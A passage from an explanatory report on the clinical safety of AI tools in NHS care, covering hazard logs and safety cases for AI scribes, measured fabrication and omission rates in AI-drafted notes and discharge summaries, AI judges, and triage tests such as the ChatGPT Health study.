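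NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but the law currently requires health bodies only to "have regard to" them. Parliament has strengthened the law on such standards, which has provided for a duty to comply since July 2025 and has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. The focus groups wanted clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards, and lighter requirements for low-risk products.

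### Finding the hazards

Engineers have several formal methods for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they consider how each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. With STPA, a newer method, engineers examine the instructions that pass between people and machines to determine when each would be unsafe.

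A simpler method works well in a meeting of clinicians and IT staff. They write down each step in the process and ask what happens if its result is missing, wrong, late or attached to the wrong patient. For a scribe, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Missing | Wrong | Late | Wrong patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the visit | The microphone cuts out halfway | Background noise hides a "not" | Recording starts after the patient has listed her medicines | The previous patient's recording is still running |
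| Draft the note | The draft leaves out chest pain | The draft says "no known drug allergies" for an allergic patient | The draft appears after the clinic has ended | The draft gives the patient her brother's illness |
| Approve the note | Nobody signs it | The doctor signs without reading | The doctor signs three days later | The doctor has the wrong chart open |
| File and send | The letter never leaves | The letter carries an old medicines list | The letter arrives after the appointment | The letter goes to someone else's address |

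The "late" column contains hazards that an accuracy test would miss. An accurate draft can still be dangerous if the doctor sees eighteen other patients before reading it, because she can no longer remember what this patient said.

The same questions apply to referrals. Oskrochi and colleagues list a case in which a Cerner electronic record system sent clinical orders, including referrals, to the wrong locations, so nobody carried them out. The fault caused at least 149 incidents of patient harm. Asking "what if this order goes to the wrong place, and who would notice?" might have revealed the fault before it harmed anyone.

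The method's results depend heavily on who takes part. A team without a ward clerk may not know that the ward prints its notes at four o'clock and works from the paper copy all evening. The method can also miss harm that occurs only when two things fail at once, because it examines one step at a time.

Some safety engineers now use language models to suggest hazards. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, few of them about medical devices. It found that the models quickly produce useful candidates, but also miss rare hazards, repeat themselves and give unsupported risk scores. A model may therefore be a helpful addition to a hazard analysis meeting, but a long list from a model is poor evidence that the list is complete.

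### One entry in the log

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her throat closed up the last time she took penicillin, and the scribe writes "no known drug allergies". A hypothetical hospital might log this hazard with a risk score from 1 to 5 that combines severity and likelihood. It would accept a score of 2 if reducing the risk further were impractical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note records a penicillin allergy as absent |
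| Causes | The software mishears the patient, or its template fills in "none" when it finds no allergy |
| Effect | A later prescriber trusts the note and gives penicillin; the patient has a reaction, from a rash to a fatal collapse |
| Severity | Major: one patient could die |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium |
| Initial risk | 3 |
| Controls in the software | The scribe can't change the allergy list, leaves the line blank if it finds no clear statement, and blocks approval if the draft contradicts the existing list |
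| Controls by people | The doctor confirms the allergy line separately; staff ask about allergies again before giving a drug |
| Likelihood after controls | Very low |
| Remaining risk | 2 |
| Owner and review | Clinical Safety Officer; review at every model update |

The controls make the reaction less likely but no less severe, so the lower score comes entirely from the change in likelihood from "medium" to "very low". The hospital needs evidence for that change.

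The software controls are fairly easy to check. A tester can try to make the scribe alter the allergy list, or submit a draft that contradicts the list and see whether the software blocks approval. But the block only protects patients whose allergy is already on record. A patient who mentions her allergy for the first time depends on the blank-line rule, the doctor and whoever asks her again.

For those patients the hospital needs an error rate. Suppose it plays the scribe 300 recordings in which a patient reports a new penicillin allergy, and the scribe never writes "none". The true error rate could still be above zero. If each recording is an independent test, the highest rate $p$ that fits this result with 95% confidence comes from

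$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 300$, the error rate could be as high as 1%. If 2,000 patients a year report a new penicillin allergy, that means up to 20 false notes a year. Doctors would miss 2 of those 20 if they caught 90%, or 10 if they caught half. To lower the limit to 2 a year before doctors review the notes, the hospital would need about 3,000 recordings without an error.

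Few hospitals could collect that many, but without some evidence a rating of "very low" is a guess. They could use acted consultations and the developer's own test results, and they could measure how often doctors notice a planted false allergy entry.

NHS England's hazard log template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". People interpret these terms in very different ways, according to *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) by Safehand, a consultancy that trains safety officers. The confusion can change the result. If a team assumes that doctors will check the notes when it sets the initial risk, and then lists the same check as a control that lowers the risk, it has counted the check twice.

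### A short safety case

The hazard log covers each hazard separately, while the safety case is meant to show that the whole system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts (test results, for example), and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

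The invented hospital's main claim might be that version 4.1 of the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes of outpatient visits in English, with one patient in the room, if a doctor approves each note before it enters the record. It could support this with four smaller claims:

- **The hospital has found the important hazards.** The evidence is the developer's hazard log, the records of the hospital's own meetings, and incident reports from hospitals that already use the scribe.
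- **The controls work.** The evidence is the tests on recordings, the attempts to get round the software's blocks, and the results with planted errors.
- **The remaining risk is no worse than before.** The evidence is an audit that compares the scribe's notes with notes that doctors typed themselves.
- **The hospital will notice if things get worse.** The evidence is a monitoring plan, with a named person who has the authority to switch the scribe off.

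The argument is that a system is acceptably safe if the team has found its hazards, controlled them, compared the remaining risk with that of the old way of working, and kept monitoring the system. Stating these claims separately shows critics which one to challenge. For example, if nobody from the interpreting service attended the hazard analysis meetings, the claim that the team found the hazards is weak for patients who don't speak English, so the main safety claim has to exclude them.

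### Objections and replies

When a hospital first fills in its hazard log, it usually has no error rate of its own, so the team guesses the likelihoods. A rating of "very low" may only mean that nobody in the room could remember the hazard occurring. These guesses still help the team decide which hazards to tackle first, and writing them down shows what needs measuring, but they don't justify telling a board that the risk is acceptable.

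Many hazard logs also rely on "the clinician will check" as a control. It can appear next to fabrications, omissions, wrong doses and wrong patients, so the log seems to contain dozens of controls when it contains one. If the doctor is exhausted, that control fails for every hazard at once. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires users to review every output, but it also lists automation bias, which can make that review less reliable, as a risk that hospitals must reduce.

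Hospitals can't simply drop the doctor's review, because she may be the only person who both heard the conversation and reads the note. They can add controls that work when she is tired, such as the block on contradictory allergies. They can also limit the credit her review gets in the log to what experiments on reviewers support.

Model updates are a harder problem. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products run on a language model maintained by another company, which may change the model in ways the product's owner can't control. The hospital's results from its 300 recordings would then be evidence about a model it no longer uses. NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including changes to the AI model. With those rights, a hospital could refuse an update until the new version has passed the same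 tests.

Lee and colleagues also favour continually updating safety cases with monitoring data. The invented hospital could add a limit to its claim about allergies, such as one false note per 1,000 relevant visits, and reopen the case whenever an audit suggests the scribe has exceeded that limit. This seems clearly better than a document nobody reads after launch. However, their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show that the idea works in a clinic.

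Monitoring can easily miss rare errors. If the scribe makes the allergy error in one relevant visit per 1,000, a monthly audit of 100 such visits has about a 10% chance of finding even one. Auditors also need a record of the visit to compare with the note. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that hospitals should normally delete audio and transcripts once a clinician has verified the summary, unless they have a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring performance. A hospital that wants a living safety case must therefore decide before launch which recordings it will keep.

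It is also unclear how much harm safety cases prevent. After many reported incidents with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, the FDA began recommending safety cases to pump makers in draft guidance in 2010. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the number of incidents then fell.

### What NHS England asks of hospitals

Version 3 of the scribing guidance, published on 29 July 2026, is the current one. NHS England asks organisations that adopt a scribe to:

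- appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and complete the DCB0160 work, including a safety case, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring
- obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report, and ask for evidence on errors and omissions from the kinds of clinician who will use the product
- make sure that users review and approve each output before anyone acts on it, and train them to do so
- check that the scribe works for people with different accents, and for those with speech impairments or English as a second language
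- collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer
- review any new function in case it turns the product into a medical device.

A hospital may run a pilot for up to four months, but the supplier must still meet every requirement. Without these rules, a hospital could use a scribe that doesn't meet the requirements for years by calling it a pilot.

The demand for independent monitoring data is the most useful item on the list. A supplier can report how often doctors edit its drafts, but few edits could mean either that the drafts are good or that doctors are reviewing them carelessly. The hospital can find out which by checking a sample of drafts against recordings.

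NHS England leaves much of the difficult work to each hospital, which must define its own measures of accuracy. It also runs a national registry of scribe suppliers and their submitted documents, but suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete and does not endorse the products, so a registry entry is not proof of safety. It has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027, which should help if hospitals don't just copy them.

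### How many tools have a safety case

The claim that about three in four digital tools in a typical NHS trust lack proof of compliance comes from Oskrochi and colleagues. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services.) In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital tools each used and how many of those had a safety case report under each standard.

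Of these organisations, 204 replied, though not all gave usable figures. In the median trust, 24.5% of tools had reports under both standards. The claim is therefore accurate if "lack proof" means lacking at least one of the two reports. Across all tools with data, 17.3% had both reports and 70.1% had neither. The overall share with both is lower than the median trust's, probably because trusts with many tools did worse.

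The researchers also say that more than 10,000 tools have no documented assurance. They extrapolated that figure from the 8,536 tools with complete answers, of which 5,982 had no documented assurance, by assuming that the rest were similar. They counted each installation separately, so a product used in fifty trusts counts fifty times. That is reasonable here, because every trust needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

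The study covers digital tools in general and gives no separate figure for AI. It also leaves out GP practices, where many scribes are in use. Trusts seem to have counted different things, since one reported 1,115 tools and others reported 3. The researchers think the real gap is wider, because some trusts left out systems that the standards cover. It could be narrower in one respect, because at least one organisation said it did not record whether suppliers had provided their reports. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services and could gain from alarming results, but the numbers come from the trusts.

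The share of tools with a good safety case is presumably lower than 17.3%. The researchers did not judge the quality of the reports, and they describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody had updated after the system changed.

The extent of this danger is disputed. A council of Clinical Safety Officers has argued that old systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. The researchers reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time. One version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, gave wrong scores for seven years, affecting at least 260,000 people. The council's argument is reasonable for an old appointments system, but it doesn't justify the lack of a safety case for a recently introduced AI scribe.

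Compliance is possible, since 13 organisations reported both documents for every tool, and the largest of them had 50 tools. But nobody monitors compliance centrally, and a trust that skips the work may not be challenged. In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up based on the written comments in the replies. They concluded that knowledge, governance, process and workforce were all inadequate, according to Healthcare in Europe. They proposed combining central assessment of products with local risk management, stronger enforcement and a professional workforce of safety officers (BMJ Group, 2026). Central assessment would save each trust from examining the same scribe from scratch. Each trust would still have to manage local risks, because only its own staff know whether they have let the scribe write to the allergy list.

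## Tests of AI-written records against their sources

A safety case for an AI scribe needs an error rate, which researchers usually measure by comparing the scribe's drafts with their source material. The source is the recording or transcript for a consultation note, and the patient's hospital record for a discharge summary. Researchers can run these tests on stored cases, so bad drafts don't put patients at risk.

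### How reviewers score a draft

Reviewers find fabrications by splitting the draft into single statements and looking for each one in the source. They then find omissions by checking whether the draft includes each clinically relevant fact from the source. Finally, they grade how much harm each error could do.

Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has had a cough for three weeks, coughed up blood on Tuesday, and takes 5 mg of ramipril for his blood pressure. He also complains about the parking. The doctor orders a chest X-ray. Reviewers might score the scribe's draft like this:

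| Draft | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cough for three weeks" | The patient said so | Supported |
| "Takes ramipril 10 mg" | The patient said 5 mg | Fabrication, serious |
| "Chest clear on examination" | Nobody mentioned an examination | Fabrication, serious |
| "Plan: chest X-ray" | The doctor said so | Supported |
| Nothing | He coughed up blood | Omission, serious |
| Nothing | He complained about the parking | No error |

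Some researchers classify the two fabrications in this table separately, calling the wrong dose an inaccuracy because it contradicts the source. Others count both together, so the two groups' totals aren't directly comparable.

The score measures whether a draft is faithful to its source, but the source may be wrong, as it was for the woman with the sore knee. A test that starts from a clean transcript also leaves out speech recognition errors.

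### Rates per sentence, per note and per patient

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, scored 450 notes in this way. All of them worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. In most of their 18 rounds, the language model GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock GP consultations, and the team changed the model's instructions between rounds. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

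The doctors found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). By count, there were about nine omissions for every fabrication. The omission percentage is only about twice the fabrication percentage because it is a share of the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes and full of greetings and repetition.

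In Asgari and colleagues' study, major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84, so a hospital that tests only for fabrications would miss most of the major errors. They stress that a fabrication is more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were far more common.

The same errors also look very different depending on the unit. There were 84 major fabrications in 12,999 sentences, which is 0.65%, and the average note had about 29 sentences. If errors fall at random, the chance of at least one in $n$ sentences is

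$$1 - (1 - 0.0065)^{n}$$

| Unit | Share with at least one major fabrication |
|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.65% |
| Note of 29 sentences | 17% |
| Patient with five such notes | 61% |

Errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, so the last two figures are probably too high. They also don't account for corrections to the drafts. Still, a developer could truthfully advertise that over 99% of its sentences contain no major fabrication, even if about one note in six contains one. Buyers should ask what a rate counts, such as sentences or notes, especially as Texas has reached a settlement with one developer over its accuracy claims.

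*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, so the range is probably wide partly because studies measured fabrication in different units. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies. Only two of them tested a system on data from outside the institutions that developed it, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

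The 1.47% doesn't describe any one product either, because it combines results from good and bad instructions. In one round, the team had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note, and the notes contained 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total. A comparable round without the extra step had nine. Clearer instructions, including one to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked the information, then cut major omissions from 24 to 10. A developer can therefore change the error rate a great deal without changing the model, so hospitals need new test results when either the instructions or the model changes.

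Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful design can bring AI error rates below those of human note-takers, but their evidence is mixed. They compare their best rounds with an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. When they scored notes by their own clinicians, those notes had slightly more fabrications than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

### Discharge summaries

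Two studies at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested discharge summaries written by earlier models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 write a summary from the doctor's note for each of 100 emergency visits. Two emergency doctors checked each summary against the note. They found fabrications in 42% of summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only 33% had no errors.

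The 42% and 1.47% rates are not directly comparable because the first is a share of summaries and the second is a share of sentences. If the 191 fabrications that Asgari and colleagues found were spread at random, about 35% of their notes would contain at least one, so the two studies found fairly similar rates.

Some of the fabrications at UCSF came from the test itself, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes and GPT-4 invented something to fill a gap in 15 cases. Williams and colleagues excluded these errors, along with invented follow-up instructions and advice on when to return, which were often medically appropriate. They found no other errors in 47% of the summaries.

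Invented follow-up is more worrying than the filled gaps, which can reasonably be ignored. In 11 cases, GPT-4 described specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, such as visits to rheumatology and neurology. A GP who reads that the hospital has arranged a neurology appointment has no reason to make a referral, so the patient may never see a neurologist. The omissions included abnormal examination findings, scan results and, in one summary, a concern that the patient had overdosed on paracetamol.

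The second UCSF study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), added a comparison with doctors. It covered 100 hospital stays of three to six days. For each stay, senior doctors scored a summary by a physician and one by a language model without knowing which was which. They graded potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 or more meant possible permanent harm.

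| Measure | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm score of one error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Errors scoring 4 or more | 6 | 5 |
| Average harm score of a whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |

The AI summaries contained more errors than the human ones, but a typical AI error was no more dangerous than a typical human one. The reviewers found the AI summaries less complete but still rated the two kinds about equally overall, probably because the AI summaries were shorter and more coherent. An overall quality score can therefore hide a difference in errors.

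AI did slightly worse on handoff notes, which emergency doctors write for the team taking over a patient. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI notes scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' notes scored 4.90. For patient safety, the scores were 4.06 and 4.50.

Researchers at Imperial College London report a much better result for AI from a larger comparison. They took 1,294 real hospital stays and used an AI summary for half and the original clinician's summary for the rest. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged them without knowing which were written by AI. The doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' summaries with only minor changes. They also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy and completeness, and found them less likely to contain potentially harmful errors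 or gaps.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points with about 647 summaries on each side. The comparison is fair in that the human summaries came from ordinary hospital work. The doctors would not have approved 30% of them without bigger changes, though these summaries had presumably already gone to GPs. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore come from how rushed the original writers were. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is small and fairly old, so newer models might do even better.

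However, Imperial's figures come from a short account on its website, which gives approval rates but no count of fabrications or omissions. Approval is weaker evidence, since a doctor may be willing to sign a fluent summary that leaves out a drug. A smaller study from the same group, Goldsmith (2026), *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, tested GPT-4 on nine hospital stays set aside during development. Doctors were willing to sign eight of the nine summaries, some after minor changes, but rated the clinical section accurate in only seven, so they were willing to sign at least one with an inaccurate clinical section, though their changes may have corrected it. These doctors had helped to design the AI's instructions.

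Imperial's result is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn UCSF's, because the two teams used different models, patients and measures. A hospital choosing a product would learn more from a blinded comparison on the scale of Imperial's that also counted errors as UCSF did.

### Draft replies to patients

Replies to patients are harder to score because a good reply often includes things that are not in the source. A doctor may ask a question, offer reassurance or suggest a blood test that the patient never mentioned. Researchers therefore often compare the AI draft with a clinician's reply.

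Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) took this approach at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. Clinicians had written all the replies. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and tested AI drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

Their method estimates how much editing a draft would need. It matches the content of the draft with the clinician's reply, then counts what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it:

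$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched}}{\text{matched} + \text{deleted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched}}{\text{matched} + \text{added}}$$

The final score combines recall and precision, and the researchers interpret it as the share of editing that the draft saves. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what good replies contain, scored 26%. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to write (recall), but only 20% of the drafts' content was wanted (precision).

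Clinicians' own replies also scored low, at 24%, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Most of the "editing" therefore reflects differences in style and judgement between clinicians, and a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong. Dartmouth's news article *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend longer editing replies than writing them, but the study didn't measure time, and the hospital did not allow the models to be used for live messages.

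In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's article, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly sick. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Checking the draft against her message would not reveal this omission, because she hadn't mentioned pregnancy.

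Further training raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%, close to the clinicians' figure. This share doesn't measure whether the models asked the right questions.

Other studies test drafts from systems already in use. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared draft replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. Some drafts came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and others from two models that a hospital ran itself. Clinicians rated Epic's drafts lower, with the widest gaps in completeness and empathy and a smaller one in correctness. Because the messages were few, selected and from one specialty, the study is weak evidence of how often Epic's drafts are unsafe in general.

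*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, whose safety results vary widely. In one, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages carried a risk of severe harm or death. In another, urologists found minimal harm in replies to 100 real messages but considered only 47% of the replies acceptable. The studies differed in their patients, their models and what the reviewers counted as a bad reply, so an average of these figures would mean very little.

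### How many notes a test needs

The rule from the penicillin example, three divided by the sample size, also applies to whole notes. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. A hospital that writes 1,000 notes a day could have ten drafts with serious errors a day. If the reviewers find one serious error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 16 a day. To show that the rate is no higher than one a day, the hospital would need to review about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors.

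This is expensive but possible. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note, and each note needed two doctors. At that price, 3,000 notes would cost £30,000, plus the cost of senior clinicians' time to settle disagreements. Those notes were of mock GP visits, though, and checking a summary of a two-week hospital stay would take much longer.

Small tests are a particular problem for hazard logs. Asgari and colleagues suggest rating an error's likelihood as "very low" if it affects fewer than 1% of notes, but they tested only 25 notes in each round. Even a round with no errors would fit a true rate of 11%. One of their best rounds had a single major fabrication, which fits a true rate from about 0.1% to 20%. Tests of this size can help a developer choose between instructions, but they can't support a "very low" rating.

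The sample also has to include enough difficult cases. If 5% of a hospital's patients use an interpreter, a random sample of 300 notes will include about 15 of theirs. Even if those 15 contain no errors, the error rate for that group could be as high as 18%. The hospital would do better to add notes from interpreted visits and report those results separately.

All these figures describe drafts, so they don't measure how many errors reach the record. That depends on how many errors doctors catch in review, and experiments show that they miss some. Doctors who score notes for researchers are told to look for mistakes and have the source in front of them, whereas a doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic may lack both the transcript and the time to check it.

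Clinicians may also ignore the drafts. Hu and colleagues describe two studies in live care where staff used only 12% and 20% of the replies AI drafted for them. An unused draft does no direct harm, even if it contains errors, but it also saves no work.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) comes closer to showing how clinicians behave in practice. It uses 146,681 records from Stanford's hospital system, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the final reply. But a doctor can make few edits because of careless reading, and may make many only to suit their own style. Researchers therefore have to observe clinicians at work to learn what they do with drafts, as in a pilot that covered 384 discharges.

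### AI judges

Because doctors' time is expensive, many researchers now use a second language model to score drafts. They give this AI judge the draft, a list of criteria and usually the source, and ask it for a score or a list of errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that used AI judges for medical tasks, including 21 on clinical documents.

Some of these studies also measured how well the judges agreed with human experts:

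| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that match | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The first measure can be badly misleading when errors are rare. A judge that called every sentence in the notes from Asgari and colleagues "supported" would agree with the doctors 98.5% of the time without finding a single fabrication. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

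$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The useless judge would score zero. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59.

AI judges do best on narrow questions with clear criteria. One judge, asked to check facts, agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays. Seegmiller and colleagues trained a small judge to match sentences between drafts and replies. It agreed with human annotators 96% of the time, though matching sentences is easier than deciding whether a missing symptom matters.

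Experts often disagree, which also affects the results. In one study, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%. A developer could make its judge look much more reliable than it is by reporting only the first figure.

Li and colleagues describe how AI judges can mistake fluent writing for accurate writing or invent faults in a good draft. In one study of clinical summaries, AI judges were poor at detecting fabrications. A recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed well with experts when it checked medical concepts (a kappa of 0.78), but its kappa fell to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. This is worrying because a judge of clinical notes has to notice small changes of that kind, such as "left" for "right".

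An AI judge may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model it checks, particularly if both come from the same model family. Hospitals such as Saint Luke's, where a second AI agent checks summaries before staff sign them, therefore need to test the two models together on notes with known errors.

The safest use of an AI judge is probably to choose which sentences doctors read first. Suppose a judge catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences. On the notes from Asgari and colleagues, it would flag about 810 of the 12,999 sentences, and 172 of those would be fabrications. Doctors would have much less to read, but the judge would still miss 19 fabrications. To estimate how many it misses, doctors have to read a random sample of the sentences it passed.

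## Tests of triage on written cases and past patients

Reviewers can check an AI-written note against a recording of the visit, but the recording doesn't contain the correct urgency rating, so researchers testing triage tools need another source for it. In a written-case test, they invent patients and compare the tool's ratings with an expert's. In retrospective validation, they run the tool on the records of past patients and compare its ratings with what happened to them.

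### Invented patients

Written cases let researchers test rare emergencies and change one detail at a time. But whoever writes a case has already decided which facts matter, and usually states them clearly. For *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a British doctor wrote ten cases to compare AI chatbots with NHS 111 online, the health service's symptom checker. The five non-urgent cases contained none of the warning signs that guidelines list. A real patient with a stomach bug, though, may also mention chest pain, and the tool has to assess whether it matters.

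The mix of cases also affects the accuracy score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but 25 of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test, and 2% in a GP practice where 20 in 1,000 patients need emergency care.

Many of these tests also contain very few emergencies. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models each recognised all 12 emergencies. A perfect score on 12 cases is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22%. The researchers also warn that these emergencies were fairly clear-cut.

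### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public and suggests how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also had findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles to care such as poor insurance, or added a misleading opinion from a friend or relative. In each of the 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

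Three doctors set the correct answers using published guidelines. They agreed closely (kappa of 0.90), though one of them had chosen the guidelines that all three used.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%). All 64 responses came from four cases describing two conditions: a worsening asthma attack, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all emergencies the tool misses, especially since 16 versions of one asthma case are closer to one patient than to 16.

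In 65% of its responses for patients who could have stayed at home, the tool recommended more care than they needed, mostly a routine appointment. The figures of 35% and 48% that the paper's abstract gives for the two extremes are accuracies, not failure rates. In borderline cases, a misleading opinion from a friend or relative raised the share of changed ratings from 3% to 13%.

For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the tool showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer.

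OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of the tool's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it built the tool for conversations with follow-up questions, which the test did not allow. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the tool is unlikely to perform better in real use, because real users give less complete information than the study's cases did.

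Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this dispute in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 cases to six other models, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Two AI judges converted free-text answers to the four levels.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
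|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of the emergencies varied from 17% to 50%. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to be seen the same day, but the judges scored that advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Most answers to these cases also gave conditions for going to the emergency department, such as a high blood sugar reading.

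Doctors also disagree about the correct answer for the asthma patient, who has used his inhaler four times without relief but can still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay his care. The doctor who audited the replication was not convinced that he had to go straight to the emergency department.

The replication weakens the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself, and they have withdrawn an earlier claim that the test format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. Their free-text test also stopped after one message. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models advised checking his glucose and ketones, and going to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check. A test with invented patients can't show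 whether a real one would follow that advice. The researchers seem to be right to call next for tests with scripted replies to the model's questions. OpenAI has also changed the product since January. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that the company announced a new version, Health in ChatGPT, in July.

### Emergency records

Records of past patients include the messy cases that written ones leave out, but researchers still need a correct answer for each patient. Many use the rating that staff gave at the time, often on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (least urgent). This measures how well a tool imitates the staff, including their mistakes, so a tool with better judgement would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* reports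 that human raters often agree only moderately, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6.

Later outcomes, such as admission or death, avoid this problem but depend on the care each patient received. Suppose a woman arrives with a severe allergic reaction, gets adrenaline within minutes and goes home that evening. Her record shows a short visit and no admission, so a tool that rated her non-urgent might look correct.

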